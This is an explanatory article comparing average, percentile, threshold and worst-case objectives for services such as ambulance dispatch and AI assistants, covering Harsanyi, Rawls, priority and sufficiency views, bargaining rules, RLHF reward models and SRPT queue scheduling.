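# Average, percentile and worst-case objectives for AI systems that serve many users

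## What is being chosen when one system serves many people?

An objective function is the number that an optimisation procedure maximises or minimises. For a system with a single user, that number can measure how well the user fares. An ambulance dispatcher, a call centre or an AI assistant serves many people with limited capacity, and a decision that helps one of them often leaves another worse off. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining individual outcomes into one number. The common rules are the average, a percentile, the share of people served within a time limit, and the outcome of the worst-off person, and they often lead to different decisions when applied to the same options.

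Economists call such a rule a social welfare function, or welfare function for short. The idea goes back to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson in the 1930s and 1940s, and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run services and divide resources, has since adopted it. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) describe a central decision maker with scarce resources to divide among n parties. Each way of dividing them gives party j a utility uⱼ, a number for how well that party fares, and so produces a list (u₁, …, uₙ). Staff, vehicles and budgets limit which lists are achievable, and the decision maker must pick one of the achievable lists. In their call-centre example, the manager sets staffing levels and the rules for routing calls. Customers of class j then wait wⱼ minutes on average, and their utility is vⱼ − cⱼwⱼ, where vⱼ is the value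 of the service to them and cⱼ is the cost of each minute of waiting.

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, formulate the problem as choosing the allocation d that maximises W(U(d)), subject to any constraints. U converts decisions into utilities, and W converts those utilities into one number. Much research goes into predicting U and searching for the best d, but W gets less attention. Bertsimas and colleagues complain that people frequently choose W ad hoc, by taking the objective that looks obvious, which in their examples always amounts to a sum.

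### The candidates

Waits are costs, so lower is better. Write w₁, …, wₙ for the waits of n users.

The *mean objective* is to minimise (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n or, in terms of utility, to maximise the average of the uⱼ. With a fixed number of users, this is equivalent to maximising the sum, and the literature also calls it utilitarian. The objective does not depend on how the total is distributed among people. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which itself adopts the sum, illustrates this limitation with a world where half the population has welfare 1 and half has 0, which scores the same as a world where everybody has 0.5. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, give two practical examples. After a natural disaster, repair crews who start in the cities restore power to more households quickly, but rural customers may have very long blackouts.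 Traffic lights set to minimise total delay can leave drivers on a minor street waiting impracticably long to cross the main road.

A *percentile objective* concerns the outcome at one rank. If the waits are sorted from shortest to longest, w₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ w₍ₙ₎, the objective for a chosen percentage p is to minimise w₍ₖ₎, where k is p per cent of n, rounded up. Engineers who run language models also use percentiles as constraints. In its speed benchmark for the model GPT-OSS 120B, the industry consortium MLCommons (2026) requires that the 99th-percentile wait for the first token (a word or piece of a word) not exceed 2 seconds in interactive use. Operators must meet this limit while they increase the amount of text the system produces per second. Any of the other measures can also be used as a constraint.

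A *threshold target* fixes a time T and maximises the share of users with wⱼ ≤ T. Ambulance planners call that share coverage. *A multi-period and bi-objective approach for locating ambulances* (2020), a study of Belo Horizonte in Brazil, defines it as the proportion of demand that ambulances can serve within a given response time. According to *Mono and Multi-objective Models for the Emergency Medical Service* (2020), on the same city, planners who site ambulance bases typically optimise coverage, average travel time or operating cost. "Ninety per cent of callers get help within eight minutes" could describe either a threshold target or a percentile objective, but a planner with a percentile objective tries to reduce the eight minutes, while one with a threshold target tries to raise the ninety per cent.

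The *max-min objective* maximises the smallest uⱼ or, for waits, minimises the largest wⱼ. The worst-off party may be a person or a group. The handbook *Operational Research* (2023) traces the criterion to the philosopher John Rawls. It also describes a refinement, which it calls leximax and others call *leximin*, that does the best possible for the worst-off, then for the second worst-off, and so on. The refinement matters when no policy can help the worst-off user. As *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* points out, one person with welfare 0 fixes the minimum at 0 whatever happens to everybody else. Max-min then rates all policies equally, whereas leximin compares them by the next worst-off person.

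Other objectives count everybody but give extra weight to people who fare badly. For waiting times, the simplest is the sum of squares, w₁² + … + wₙ². An extra minute adds 41 to that sum for someone who has already waited 20 minutes, but only 5 for someone who has waited 2. For utilities, the standard family is *alpha-fairness*, which has one parameter, alpha. Setting alpha to 0 gives the mean objective, setting it to 1 gives *proportional fairness* (maximising the sum of the logarithms of utilities), and the objective approaches max-min as alpha grows without limit. A *tail average* is the average outcome among a chosen worst-off fraction of users, such as the slowest fifth. In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

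### Ten users and three policies

Suppose a dispatcher with ten callers can follow one of three policies. Under A, eight callers wait 2 minutes and two wait 20. Under B, nine wait 5 and one waits 60. Under C, everybody waits 9.

| Measure (lower is better) | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 5.6 | 10.5 | 9 | A |
| 90th percentile (the ninth of ten) | 20 | 5 | 9 | B |
| Longest wait | 20 | 60 | 9 | C |
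| Sum of squared waits | 832 | 3,825 | 810 | C, narrowly |

The manager already knows all thirty waits exactly, so more data would not settle which policy to choose. The policies differ in who waits, and the choice of objective determines whose wait matters. The two slow callers under A could wait 36 minutes each, and A would still have the lowest mean, at 8.8 minutes. The last caller under B could wait ten hours without changing the 90th percentile. Even if the eight quick callers under A got help immediately, A's longest wait would still be longer than C's.

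Technical-looking settings can also decide which option comes first. At the 80th percentile A wins, with a wait of 2 minutes against 5 for B and 9 for C. A threshold of 4 minutes also favours A, which serves 80% of callers in time, while 8 minutes favours B, which serves 90%, and 10 minutes favours C, which serves everyone. The tail average favours C over A if it covers the slowest half of callers (9 minutes against 9.2), but A over C if it covers the slowest six (8 against 9). If the waits are raised to the power 1.9 instead of squared, A beats C by 623 to 650. With so few callers, even the definition of a percentile matters, because some software interpolates between neighbouring ranks, which puts B's 90th percentile at 10.5 minutes and makes C the winner.

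England's ambulance services have two response-time standards for the most urgent calls, a mean of 7 minutes and a 90th percentile of 15 minutes. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the mean was exactly 8 minutes and the 90th percentile was 14 minutes 23 seconds, so the services missed the first standard and met the second. They last met the mean standard in April 2021, but have met the percentile standard every month since December 2024. Some of this difference reflects where officials set the two thresholds, and the national percentile is a weighted average of the ambulance trusts' percentiles. The figures therefore don't prove that the two standards require different dispatching, but either standard alone gives an incomplete account of the services' performance.

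### How a language model comes to have one number

Unlike a dispatcher's manager, the developers of a language model can't write their objective down, because nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. They derive it from people's judgements instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) describe in three steps in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on high-quality examples. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a *reward model* on the results. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), fitted so that the probability of a person preferring y to y′ is close to σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function,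 which turns any number into a probability. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with a high average score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The reward model combines people's views into one score for each answer by pooling all their comparisons. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, the short answer's fitted score is about 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is about 0.7. The gap is the same whether everybody leans mildly towards brevity or 70 people insist on it and the other 30 find the short answer useless. The scores also don't measure how well anybody fares in absolute terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons can only identify differences in reward. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would fit the data equally well. A developer who wanted to find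 the worst-off user would need other evidence.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable when people mostly agree, but when they want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a pool of unrepresentative contractors yields an implicit aggregation rule, which should not be mistaken for the preferences of society. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue more generally that any AI system whose decisions affect more than one person poses a social choice problem, and that RLHF largely sidesteps it. The developer still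 ends up with a W, even though nobody has specified it explicitly.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

Writers on optimisation use "worst case" in two senses. It can mean the user who fares worst under a system, or, when the future is uncertain, the possible conditions that would be worst for a decision. *Robust optimisation* uses the second sense. The planner defines a set of possible conditions, without assigning them probabilities, and looks for a decision that remains feasible under any of them (*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, 2010). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers a variant developed out of concern that such plans can be overly conservative. In this variant, the planner uses probabilities but doesn't trust any single estimate of them, and so guards against the least favourable probability distribution in a set.

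Protecting against bad scenarios and protecting the worst-off people can require opposite decisions. Suppose a storm closes the main road one day in ten. Under policy D, all ten callers wait 4 minutes on clear days and 30 on stormy ones. Under policy E, nine callers wait 5 minutes and the same tenth caller always waits 25, whatever the weather. A planner who wants to protect the average wait against bad weather chooses E, because it averages 7 minutes every day, while D averages 30 in a storm. A planner who wants to protect the worst-off caller, judged by their average wait over many days, chooses D, because everyone then averages 6.6 minutes, while E leaves one person at 25. Who loses out when capacity runs short is a question about people, and "worst-off" in max-min and leximin refers to them. The tail average can cover either bad scenarios, as in finance, or people, such as those at the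 back of a queue.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned against confusing the maximin criterion of equity with the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things". The confusion is understandable because he had used the rule in his own case against utilitarianism. He later held that this rule alone cannot justify giving priority to the least advantaged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*.

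In AI training, both senses are called robustness. Xu and colleagues train on one pooled dataset and guard against a shift in preferences between the people who supplied the data and the people who later use the model. They distinguish this from earlier work that learns separate reward functions for sub-populations and applies a max-min objective to them. The two approaches overlap when the planner's set of distributions is wide enough to include a minority's data, which is the pooled data with everybody else given a weight of zero. Protection against the worst distribution then also protects that minority. The smaller the group, the wider the set has to be. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses distributionally robust optimisation in this way to control the risk to the worst-off group.

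## Which moral view does each objective express?

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. For a long time they argued about what well-being consists of and assumed that it should be added up. The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding it up in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and his argument is still the best defence of the mean objective. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) restate it with very little mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

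### Harsanyi's case for the sum

The theorem concerns options that carry known chances of various outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each person's evaluation of risky options follows expected utility theory.
2. The moral evaluation of those options, which takes everybody into account, follows the same theory.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle.)

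Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. First, one can compare any two options. Second, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Third, mixing the same chance of a third option into two others doesn't change which of them is better. Fourth, no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it spoils an otherwise better option. Given these axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better option always has the higher expected utility. One finds an outcome's utility by comparing it with a gamble. If a 9-minute wait is exactly as good for Ann as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, the wait has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where her best outcome is 1 and her worst is 0.

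Suppose Ann and Bob are the only two callers, and let V(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome with utility a for Ann and b for Bob, with V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has an even chance of a either way, and Bob has an even chance of b either way, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them. By the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise the moral value of a toss is the average over heads and tails, so

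½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b), and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

By definition, an outcome with utility a is as good for Ann as a gamble with probability a of her best outcome and probability 1 − a of her worst. If Bob gets 0 whatever happens, the overall evaluation must agree with Ann's, so V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob. Moral value is therefore a weighted sum, V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b, and the argument extends to any number of people. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them equal by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

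Harsanyi thought his philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). Critics have mostly disagreed with him about the coin tosses. If a and b are equal, the first toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the second always leaves one of them better off. Anyone who cares about equality has a reason to prefer the first toss, even though Ann and Bob themselves do not, and so to reject the third premise. Others reject the second premise because it gives no weight to the fairness of deciding by lottery who gets help. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), the theorem applies to risk, where everybody works with the same given probabilities, but does not extend to uncertainty.

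Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but questioned what its utilities measure. Suppose each person's utility, as inferred from their choices between gambles, is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Harsanyi's sum therefore favours the equal split, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Getting from the theorem to utilitarianism also requires assuming that a sure amount of well-being is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of double that amount or nothing, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit looks implausible at first.

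Rawls had a related worry, that utilities derived from gambles express a taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they show how much people care about the outcomes. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a large sum. That explains why the utilities are morally informative, but it doesn't show that they are proportional to well-being. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that if well-being has no natural unit, we can get round this problem by using gambles to define one.

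For a dispatcher, Harsanyi's argument supports minimising the average harm from waiting, which is the same as minimising the average number of minutes only if every minute is equally bad. Of the three ten-caller policies compared earlier, A has the shortest mean wait. But if the twentieth minute is much worse than the second, Harsanyi's reasoning can favour C, under which nobody waits that long. The usual objection to the mean is that it ignores how benefits are spread. A utilitarian can accept this objection when it is about minutes, and respond by measuring the harm from waiting more accurately. Someone who thinks utility itself should be spread more evenly disagrees with Harsanyi's conclusion and has to give up one of his premises.

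### Two choices behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi had a second argument, which he restated in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). In it, a person chooses between two social systems without knowing which position they will occupy in either, and has the same chance, 1/n, of being each of the n members. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which here is the members' average utility, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. On this view, self-interest would lead the person to choose the system with the higher average.

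Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, uses a similar device but reaches a different conclusion. His parties don't know their class, their talents or even what they want from life, and he doesn't let them assume a 1/n chance of each position, because they have no evidence for it. He argues that people who regard each other as equals would not agree to an enduring loss merely because it increased the total for others. They would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then adopt the *difference principle*, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged.

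Operations researchers often cite this principle as the source of the max-min objective, but Rawls applied it more narrowly, to what he calls the basic structure of society, the main institutions that shape people's prospects from birth. He compares people by their expected share of *primary goods* (rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth), which he assumes everyone wants whatever their other aims, and he does not try to measure satisfaction. The least advantaged are a broad group, such as everyone with no more income and wealth than an unskilled worker. Rawls also sets health care aside by assuming that everyone's physical needs fall within the normal range. An ambulance dispatcher who minimises the longest wait departs from him on all of these points. Chen and Hooker think that the principle can plausibly be extended to distribution in general, particularly when combined with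 a concern for efficiency, but that extension has to be defended separately.

One of Harsanyi's two objections to the max-min rule was that it is extremely cautious. In his example, someone must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person who judges options by their worst outcome must stay in New York, however safe the flight or good the job. The same person could never cross a street. Behind the veil of ignorance, following the rule amounts to assuming that one will almost certainly be the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi saw no rational justification for that assumption.

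Harsanyi's objection is hard to answer as an argument about gambling. But in the revised edition of his book, Rawls denies that the difference principle depends on extreme aversion to risk, and his 1974 paper gives reasons for it that don't use the rule for choosing under uncertainty. The idea that nobody should have to accept a lasting loss for the sake of a larger total doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, so Harsanyi's objection doesn't refute it.

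Harsanyi's other objection was that max-min lets a small gain to one person outweigh large losses to others. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The cancer patient is worse off, so he gets the drug under the difference principle, whereas Harsanyi thought that under both utilitarianism and common sense it should go to the patient it would help more. Rawls answered in 1974 that his criterion was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients and was "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi called this defence inept, because a country's health service has to make the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients. He asked how many people had to be affected before a different morality applied.

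Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make the difference. But Rawls's restriction depends on the kind of thing being judged, and an institution that fixes people's prospects for life differs from a single allocation in more than size. Rawls also expected hard cases to be rare among such institutions, because those that help the least advantaged usually help the people just above them too. That may be a fair assumption about an economy, but it is a poor one about a service with one free ambulance and two callers, where helping one usually delays the other. Harsanyi's antibiotic case is therefore a stronger objection to the max-min objective in the settings where engineers use it, and Rawls did not claim it for those settings.

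### Extra weight for the worse off

The *priority view*, which Derek Parfit named in his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, lies between these positions. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Unlike max-min, it doesn't give the worst-off absolute priority, so a large enough benefit to a better-off person can still outweigh a small one to a worse-off person. Parfit distinguished it from valuing equality for its own sake, which implies that there is something good about a change that makes the best-off worse off and helps nobody. On the priority view, there is nothing good about such a change. Chen and Hooker make a similar point about inequality measures such as the Gini coefficient, which can improve as much when wealth is evened out among millionaires as when a transfer helps the very poor.

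The priority view replaces the sum of well-being with the sum of a function of each person's well-being that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. Alpha-fairness has this form for any alpha above 0, and an alpha of one half corresponds to the square root. For waits, minimizing the sum of squares plays the same role. A utilitarian and a prioritarian can choose the same objective for different reasons. The utilitarian may believe that the twentieth minute of a wait is worse than the second minute, while the prioritarian may think every minute is equally bad but give more weight to people who have already waited long.

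The priority view can conflict with Harsanyi's third premise when options are risky. Suppose only one person is affected, and she can have 4 units of well-being for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0. If her own good depends on expected well-being, the gamble is better for her, since its expected value is 5. The sum of square roots favours the certain 4, because √4 is 2 and the expected square root for the gamble is only about 1.6. The priority view then recommends the option with the worse prospect for the only person affected. Some prioritarians accept this and give up the third premise for risky options, while keeping it for final outcomes. They can say that they are concerned with people who end up badly off, and that the gamble leaves her badly off half of the time. Others can deny that expected well-being is the right measure of her good, and include her caution about risk in her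 utility. The priority view also doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse off should get.

### Enough for as many as possible

Threshold targets fit best with the *sufficiency view*, which holds that what matters morally is that people have enough. Harry Frankfurt defended this view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) with a case in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units exist. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. In this case, it is hard to deny that what counts is how many people get enough.

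The case works because four units are no better than none, but few services have such a sharp threshold. The main objection to threshold targets, and a serious one, is that they ignore how far a result misses the threshold. With an eight-minute target, a nine-minute wait and a fifty-minute wait count as the same failure, and the target gives the dispatcher no reason to hurry once eight minutes have passed.

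Sufficiency theorists have an answer, but it requires more than counting the people who fall short. Roger Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), gives priority to people below the threshold at which compassion is appropriate. Among them, he holds, a benefit matters more if it is larger, reaches more people or goes to those who are worse off. This priority ends at the threshold, since it is hard to feel that the merely rich have a stronger claim to fine wine than the super-rich. A service that followed Crisp would measure how far each call overran the standard and give extra weight to the longest overruns. The published share of calls within eight minutes doesn't show how long the overruns were. Crisp would still have to explain why priority should end so abruptly at the threshold.

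A percentile objective has no obvious defender among moral philosophers. It is most similar to the threshold target, and the same objection can be made to it on behalf of the people beyond the chosen rank.

### What rational bargainers would accept

Proportional fairness comes from the theory of bargaining. In 1950, John Nash asked what two rational people would agree on if each could refuse and fall back on a default outcome. *The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, sets out the four axioms he imposed. The agreement should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one person and at least as good for the other. It should be symmetric, so that swapping the two people's positions swaps their results. It should not depend on the units or zero point used to measure each person's utility. And it should stand if other options disappear (the *independence of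 irrelevant alternatives*). The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over the default, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). With more people and defaults of zero, this becomes proportional fairness. At the solution, the percentage gains and losses from any feasible change sum to zero or less.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth condition with a monotonicity axiom. Suppose the most one person could get stays the same, but for every level that person might demand, the other can now get at least as much as before. The axiom requires that the second person not end up with less. The only rule that satisfies it and the first three conditions gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could have had.

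Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 10 units of utility in any way, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give them 5 each. If Bob can never receive more than 5, Nash's rule still gives them 5 each, because that option remains available. Ann's best possible result is still 10 but Bob's is now 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them two thirds of their best result, about 6.7 for Ann and 3.3 for Bob.

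This second rule matters to engineers because Bertsimas and colleagues treat max-min fairness as a generalisation of it, after rescaling utilities so that everyone's maximum is equal. The rule then gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have had. A remote caller whom no ambulance could reach quickly may therefore count as well served even after a long wait. Rawls's least advantaged are the people in the lowest absolute position, so max-min with rescaling and max-min without it can pick out different people as the worst-off.

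The bargaining rules rest on the idea of mutual advantage, which holds that a fair division is one that self-interested people would accept. Later theorists, including Harsanyi, showed that certain realistic bargaining procedures lead to Nash's solution or close to it. Chen and Hooker object that people who bargain from an unfair starting point will reach an unfair result. If Ann is guaranteed 6 of the 10 units even when talks fail and Bob is guaranteed none, Nash's rule gives her 8 and him 2. A defender can reply that the rule divides the gains from cooperation and was never meant to correct the starting positions. That reply is sound, but it means whoever chooses the starting positions has made much of the moral decision. Chen and Hooker also object to the third axiom, which rules out the comparisons between people that judgements of fairness seem to need.

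### Comparing one person's utility with another's

That axiom matters because the objectives need different information. Suppose Ann and Bob share an hour of a tutor's time. Each reports satisfaction in proportion to the time they get, and Ann reports it on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much of the hour each rule gives Ann, depending on Bob's scale.

| Rule | Bob reports from 0 to 1 | Bob reports from 0 to 100 |
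|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 0% |
| Max-min | 9% | 91% |
| Nash product | 50% | 50% |

Bob's experience is the same in both columns. The mean compares gains and losses, so it requires a common unit, with one point meaning the same for Ann as for Bob. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding 3 to all of Bob's scores would raise every option's total equally. Max-min requires a comparison of levels to determine who is worse off, so those 3 points could change its choice. But it doesn't depend on how much worse off someone is. If everyone's scores are on a common scale, squaring them all doesn't change the max-min choice, though it may change the mean's. Rawls regards this as an advantage of his principle, since after identifying the least advantaged group one only needs to know which arrangement is better for them. Harsanyi conceded that it made max-min a useful approximation in work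 on taxation.

Changing the unit of welfare separately for each person does not change how the Nash product ranks options, but the product still requires a zero point for each person, namely the default. Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so taking their logarithm would be meaningless until the developer had chosen a baseline answer. A threshold target requires less information about degree, since it depends only on whether each person has reached the standard, but it treats reaching the standard as equally important for everyone.

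People have long disputed whether anyone can make such comparisons. Harsanyi argued that we make them constantly, for instance when we decide which friend needs our time more. To compare himself with a student who hates fish, he would imagine being served fish while having the student's tastes and life history. He believed that the same psychological laws govern everybody's preferences, so these comparisons have correct answers even if we often get them wrong. Ng also defends comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using as a unit the smallest improvement in happiness that a person can perceive. Rawls doubted that such judgements were free of bias and preferred to compare people by primary goods, which others can check.

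Waiting times seem comparable between users because a minute is the same length for everyone, though a minute's wait may harm one caller much more than another. Ratings are more obviously hard to compare. Suppose one user gives scores from 1 to 5 and another only ever gives 4 or 5. If both go from delighted to disappointed, the first user's score falls by four points and the second's by one, so the first has four times as much influence on the average. Max-min would instead direct effort towards whoever rates most harshly, even if that person is as well served as everyone else.

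One remedy is to stretch every user's ratings to the same range, which assumes that everyone's best experience is equally good and everyone's worst equally bad. Rawls criticised this procedure, and Harsanyi, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else here, accepted that it would require arbitrary and implausible moral assumptions. A company with no better method might still sensibly use it as a convention, provided that nobody mistakes the result for a measurement of welfare.

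Clicks carry even less information. If utility is 1 when a user clicks the approval button and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of users who clicked. An operator who maximises this average has adopted a threshold target in which each user privately sets the threshold. The operator cannot distinguish a user who nearly clicked from one the answer harmed.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that choices between two answers have a similar limitation. The paper takes the population's average utility as the goal and cites Harsanyi's theorem in support. In one of its examples, 70% of users slightly prefer an option, with a utility of 1, and 30% dislike it, with a utility of −M. If M is 10, the average utility is −2.3, yet a reward model fitted in the usual way gives the option a positive score, and does so however large M becomes. Without further assumptions, no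 method can recover the average from pairwise choices alone. A developer who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises may therefore still lack the data to apply his conclusion.

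## What does minimising the average wait do to people who take longest to serve?

The mean objective is much easier to apply to waiting times than to people's opinions of an answer, because the operator of a queue can record how long everybody waits. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that a single server minimises the average wait by always working on the job that will finish soonest. This rule can make people with long requests wait longer so that others can wait less, though this happens less often than one might expect.

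### One batch of jobs

Suppose jobs of 1, 2 and 10 minutes arrive together at one server. The table shows the minute at which each job finishes.

| Rule | 1-minute job | 2-minute job | 10-minute job | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 1 | 3 | 13 | 5.67 |
| Equal sharing | 3 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Longest first | 13 | 12 | 10 | 11.67 |

Under equal sharing, each job gets a third of the server until the shortest one finishes at minute 3. The other two then get half each until the second finishes at minute 5, and the longest gets the whole server after that.

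An exchange argument shows that serving the shortest job first gives the lowest average finishing time. If a job of length a starts at time t and a shorter job of length b comes immediately after it, the two finish at t + a and t + a + b. If they are swapped, they finish at t + b and t + a + b. The pair still occupies the server for a + b minutes, so no other job's finishing time changes, and the sum of finishing times falls by a − b. Any order other than shortest first contains such a pair, so repeated swaps lower the average until the jobs run from shortest to longest. This order also minimises the average wait before a job starts, which equals the average finishing time minus the fixed average job length.

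That argument covers only rules that finish one job before starting another. Even if the server divides its time between jobs, finishing k of them takes at least as long as the k shortest jobs put together. Shortest first achieves that minimum for every k, so in a single batch it has the best mean, the best percentiles and the earliest last finish. A manager who looks only at the list of finishing times has no reason to choose another rule. The 10-minute job would finish three minutes sooner if it went first, but it would finish no sooner under equal sharing.

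A minute's delay may matter more for one job than for another. Suppose each minute of delay does c units of harm for the job of length a and d units for the job of length b. Moving the second job ahead prevents d × a units of harm and adds c × b, so the swap reduces total harm only if d/b is greater than c/a. *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, by Harchol-Balter and Scully, gives the general version, known as the cμ-rule. The server always takes the job with the highest ratio of harm per minute of delay to remaining time. In the example, the 10-minute job would go first if a minute's delay did more than ten times as much harm for it as for either of the others. A utilitarian who wants to minimise harm, rather than just waiting time, would run the queue this way.

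### When jobs keep arriving

*Shortest-remaining-processing-time* scheduling, or SRPT, extends the rule to jobs that arrive over time. The server always works on the job with the least work left, and puts it aside if a job with even less work arrives. A job's response time is the time from its arrival to its completion. Wierman (2007) explains in *Scheduling for Today's Computer Systems* that, with one server, SRPT minimises the mean response time regardless of when jobs arrive or how long they are.

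With several servers, SRPT no longer always gives the lowest average response time. Suppose two servers receive jobs of 1, 1 and 2 minutes at the start, and two more 1-minute jobs at minute 2. SRPT runs the two short jobs first, then one server works on the long job while the other sits idle until minute 2. The average response time for the five jobs is 1.6 minutes. If one server starts with the long job, both servers are free when the new jobs arrive, and the average is 1.4 minutes. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) presents a policy with a provably lower mean than SRPT for any number of servers above one, at every load and for every distribution of job sizes. The policy sometimes puts large jobs ahead of small ones to make better use of the servers. So even an operator who cares only about the average may have a reason to serve a long job early.

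Continuing arrivals can also seriously delay the long job. In the batch, the 10-minute job finished at minute 13 because the server ran out of shorter work. If a new 1-minute job arrives every minute, the server never runs out and the long job never starts, which computer scientists call *starvation*. If a short job arrives only every two minutes, the long job gets half of the server's time and finishes after about 20 minutes. If one arrives every 75 seconds, the long job gets a fifth of the server's time and finishes after about 50 minutes. *PSBS* (2014), a paper on scheduling jobs by their estimated size, describes outright starvation as worrying but apparently rare in practice.

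### How much long jobs lose

*Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* (Bansal and Harchol-Balter, 2001) compares SRPT with equal sharing in a standard model, where jobs arrive at random times at one server. It reports that SRPT's unfairness to large jobs is "surprisingly small". The unfairness depends mostly on the *load*, the fraction of time that the server is busy. If the load is at most one half, jobs of every size do at least as well on average under SRPT as under equal sharing, whatever the mixture of sizes.

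A simple case shows why the limit is one half. Suppose nearly all jobs take 1 minute, and a 10-minute job turns up only rarely. Write ρ for the load. Under equal sharing, a job of length x takes x/(1 − ρ) minutes on average, so the long job takes 10/(1 − ρ). Under SRPT it goes through three stages:

- It waits for the queue of short jobs to clear, which takes ρ/(2(1 − ρ)²) minutes on average.
- It gets through its first nine minutes of work in 9/(1 − ρ) minutes, because new short jobs keep interrupting it.
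- It completes its last minute without interruption, since it is now shorter than any new arrival.

The sum of these three is less than 10/(1 − ρ) when ρ is below one half, equal to it when ρ is one half, and greater when ρ is above one half. The table gives average response times in minutes.

| Load | Long job, SRPT | Long job, equal sharing | Short jobs, SRPT | Short jobs, equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
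| 0.25 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 136 | 100 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 371 | 200 | 10.5 | 20 |

At a load of 0.95, SRPT saves each short job about nine and a half minutes but delays each of the rare long jobs by almost three hours. These long delays have little effect on the average over all jobs because so few jobs are long.

The result is very different if long jobs are common. Suppose one job in ten takes 10 minutes, so that long jobs make up slightly more than half of the work. At a load of 0.95, a long job finishes in about 116 minutes on average under SRPT and 200 under equal sharing. Long jobs finish sooner under SRPT because it completes one before starting the next, while equal sharing makes them slow one another down. At any load below 1, a job's average time is no longer under SRPT than under equal sharing if jobs of its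 length or shorter take up at most half of the server's time.

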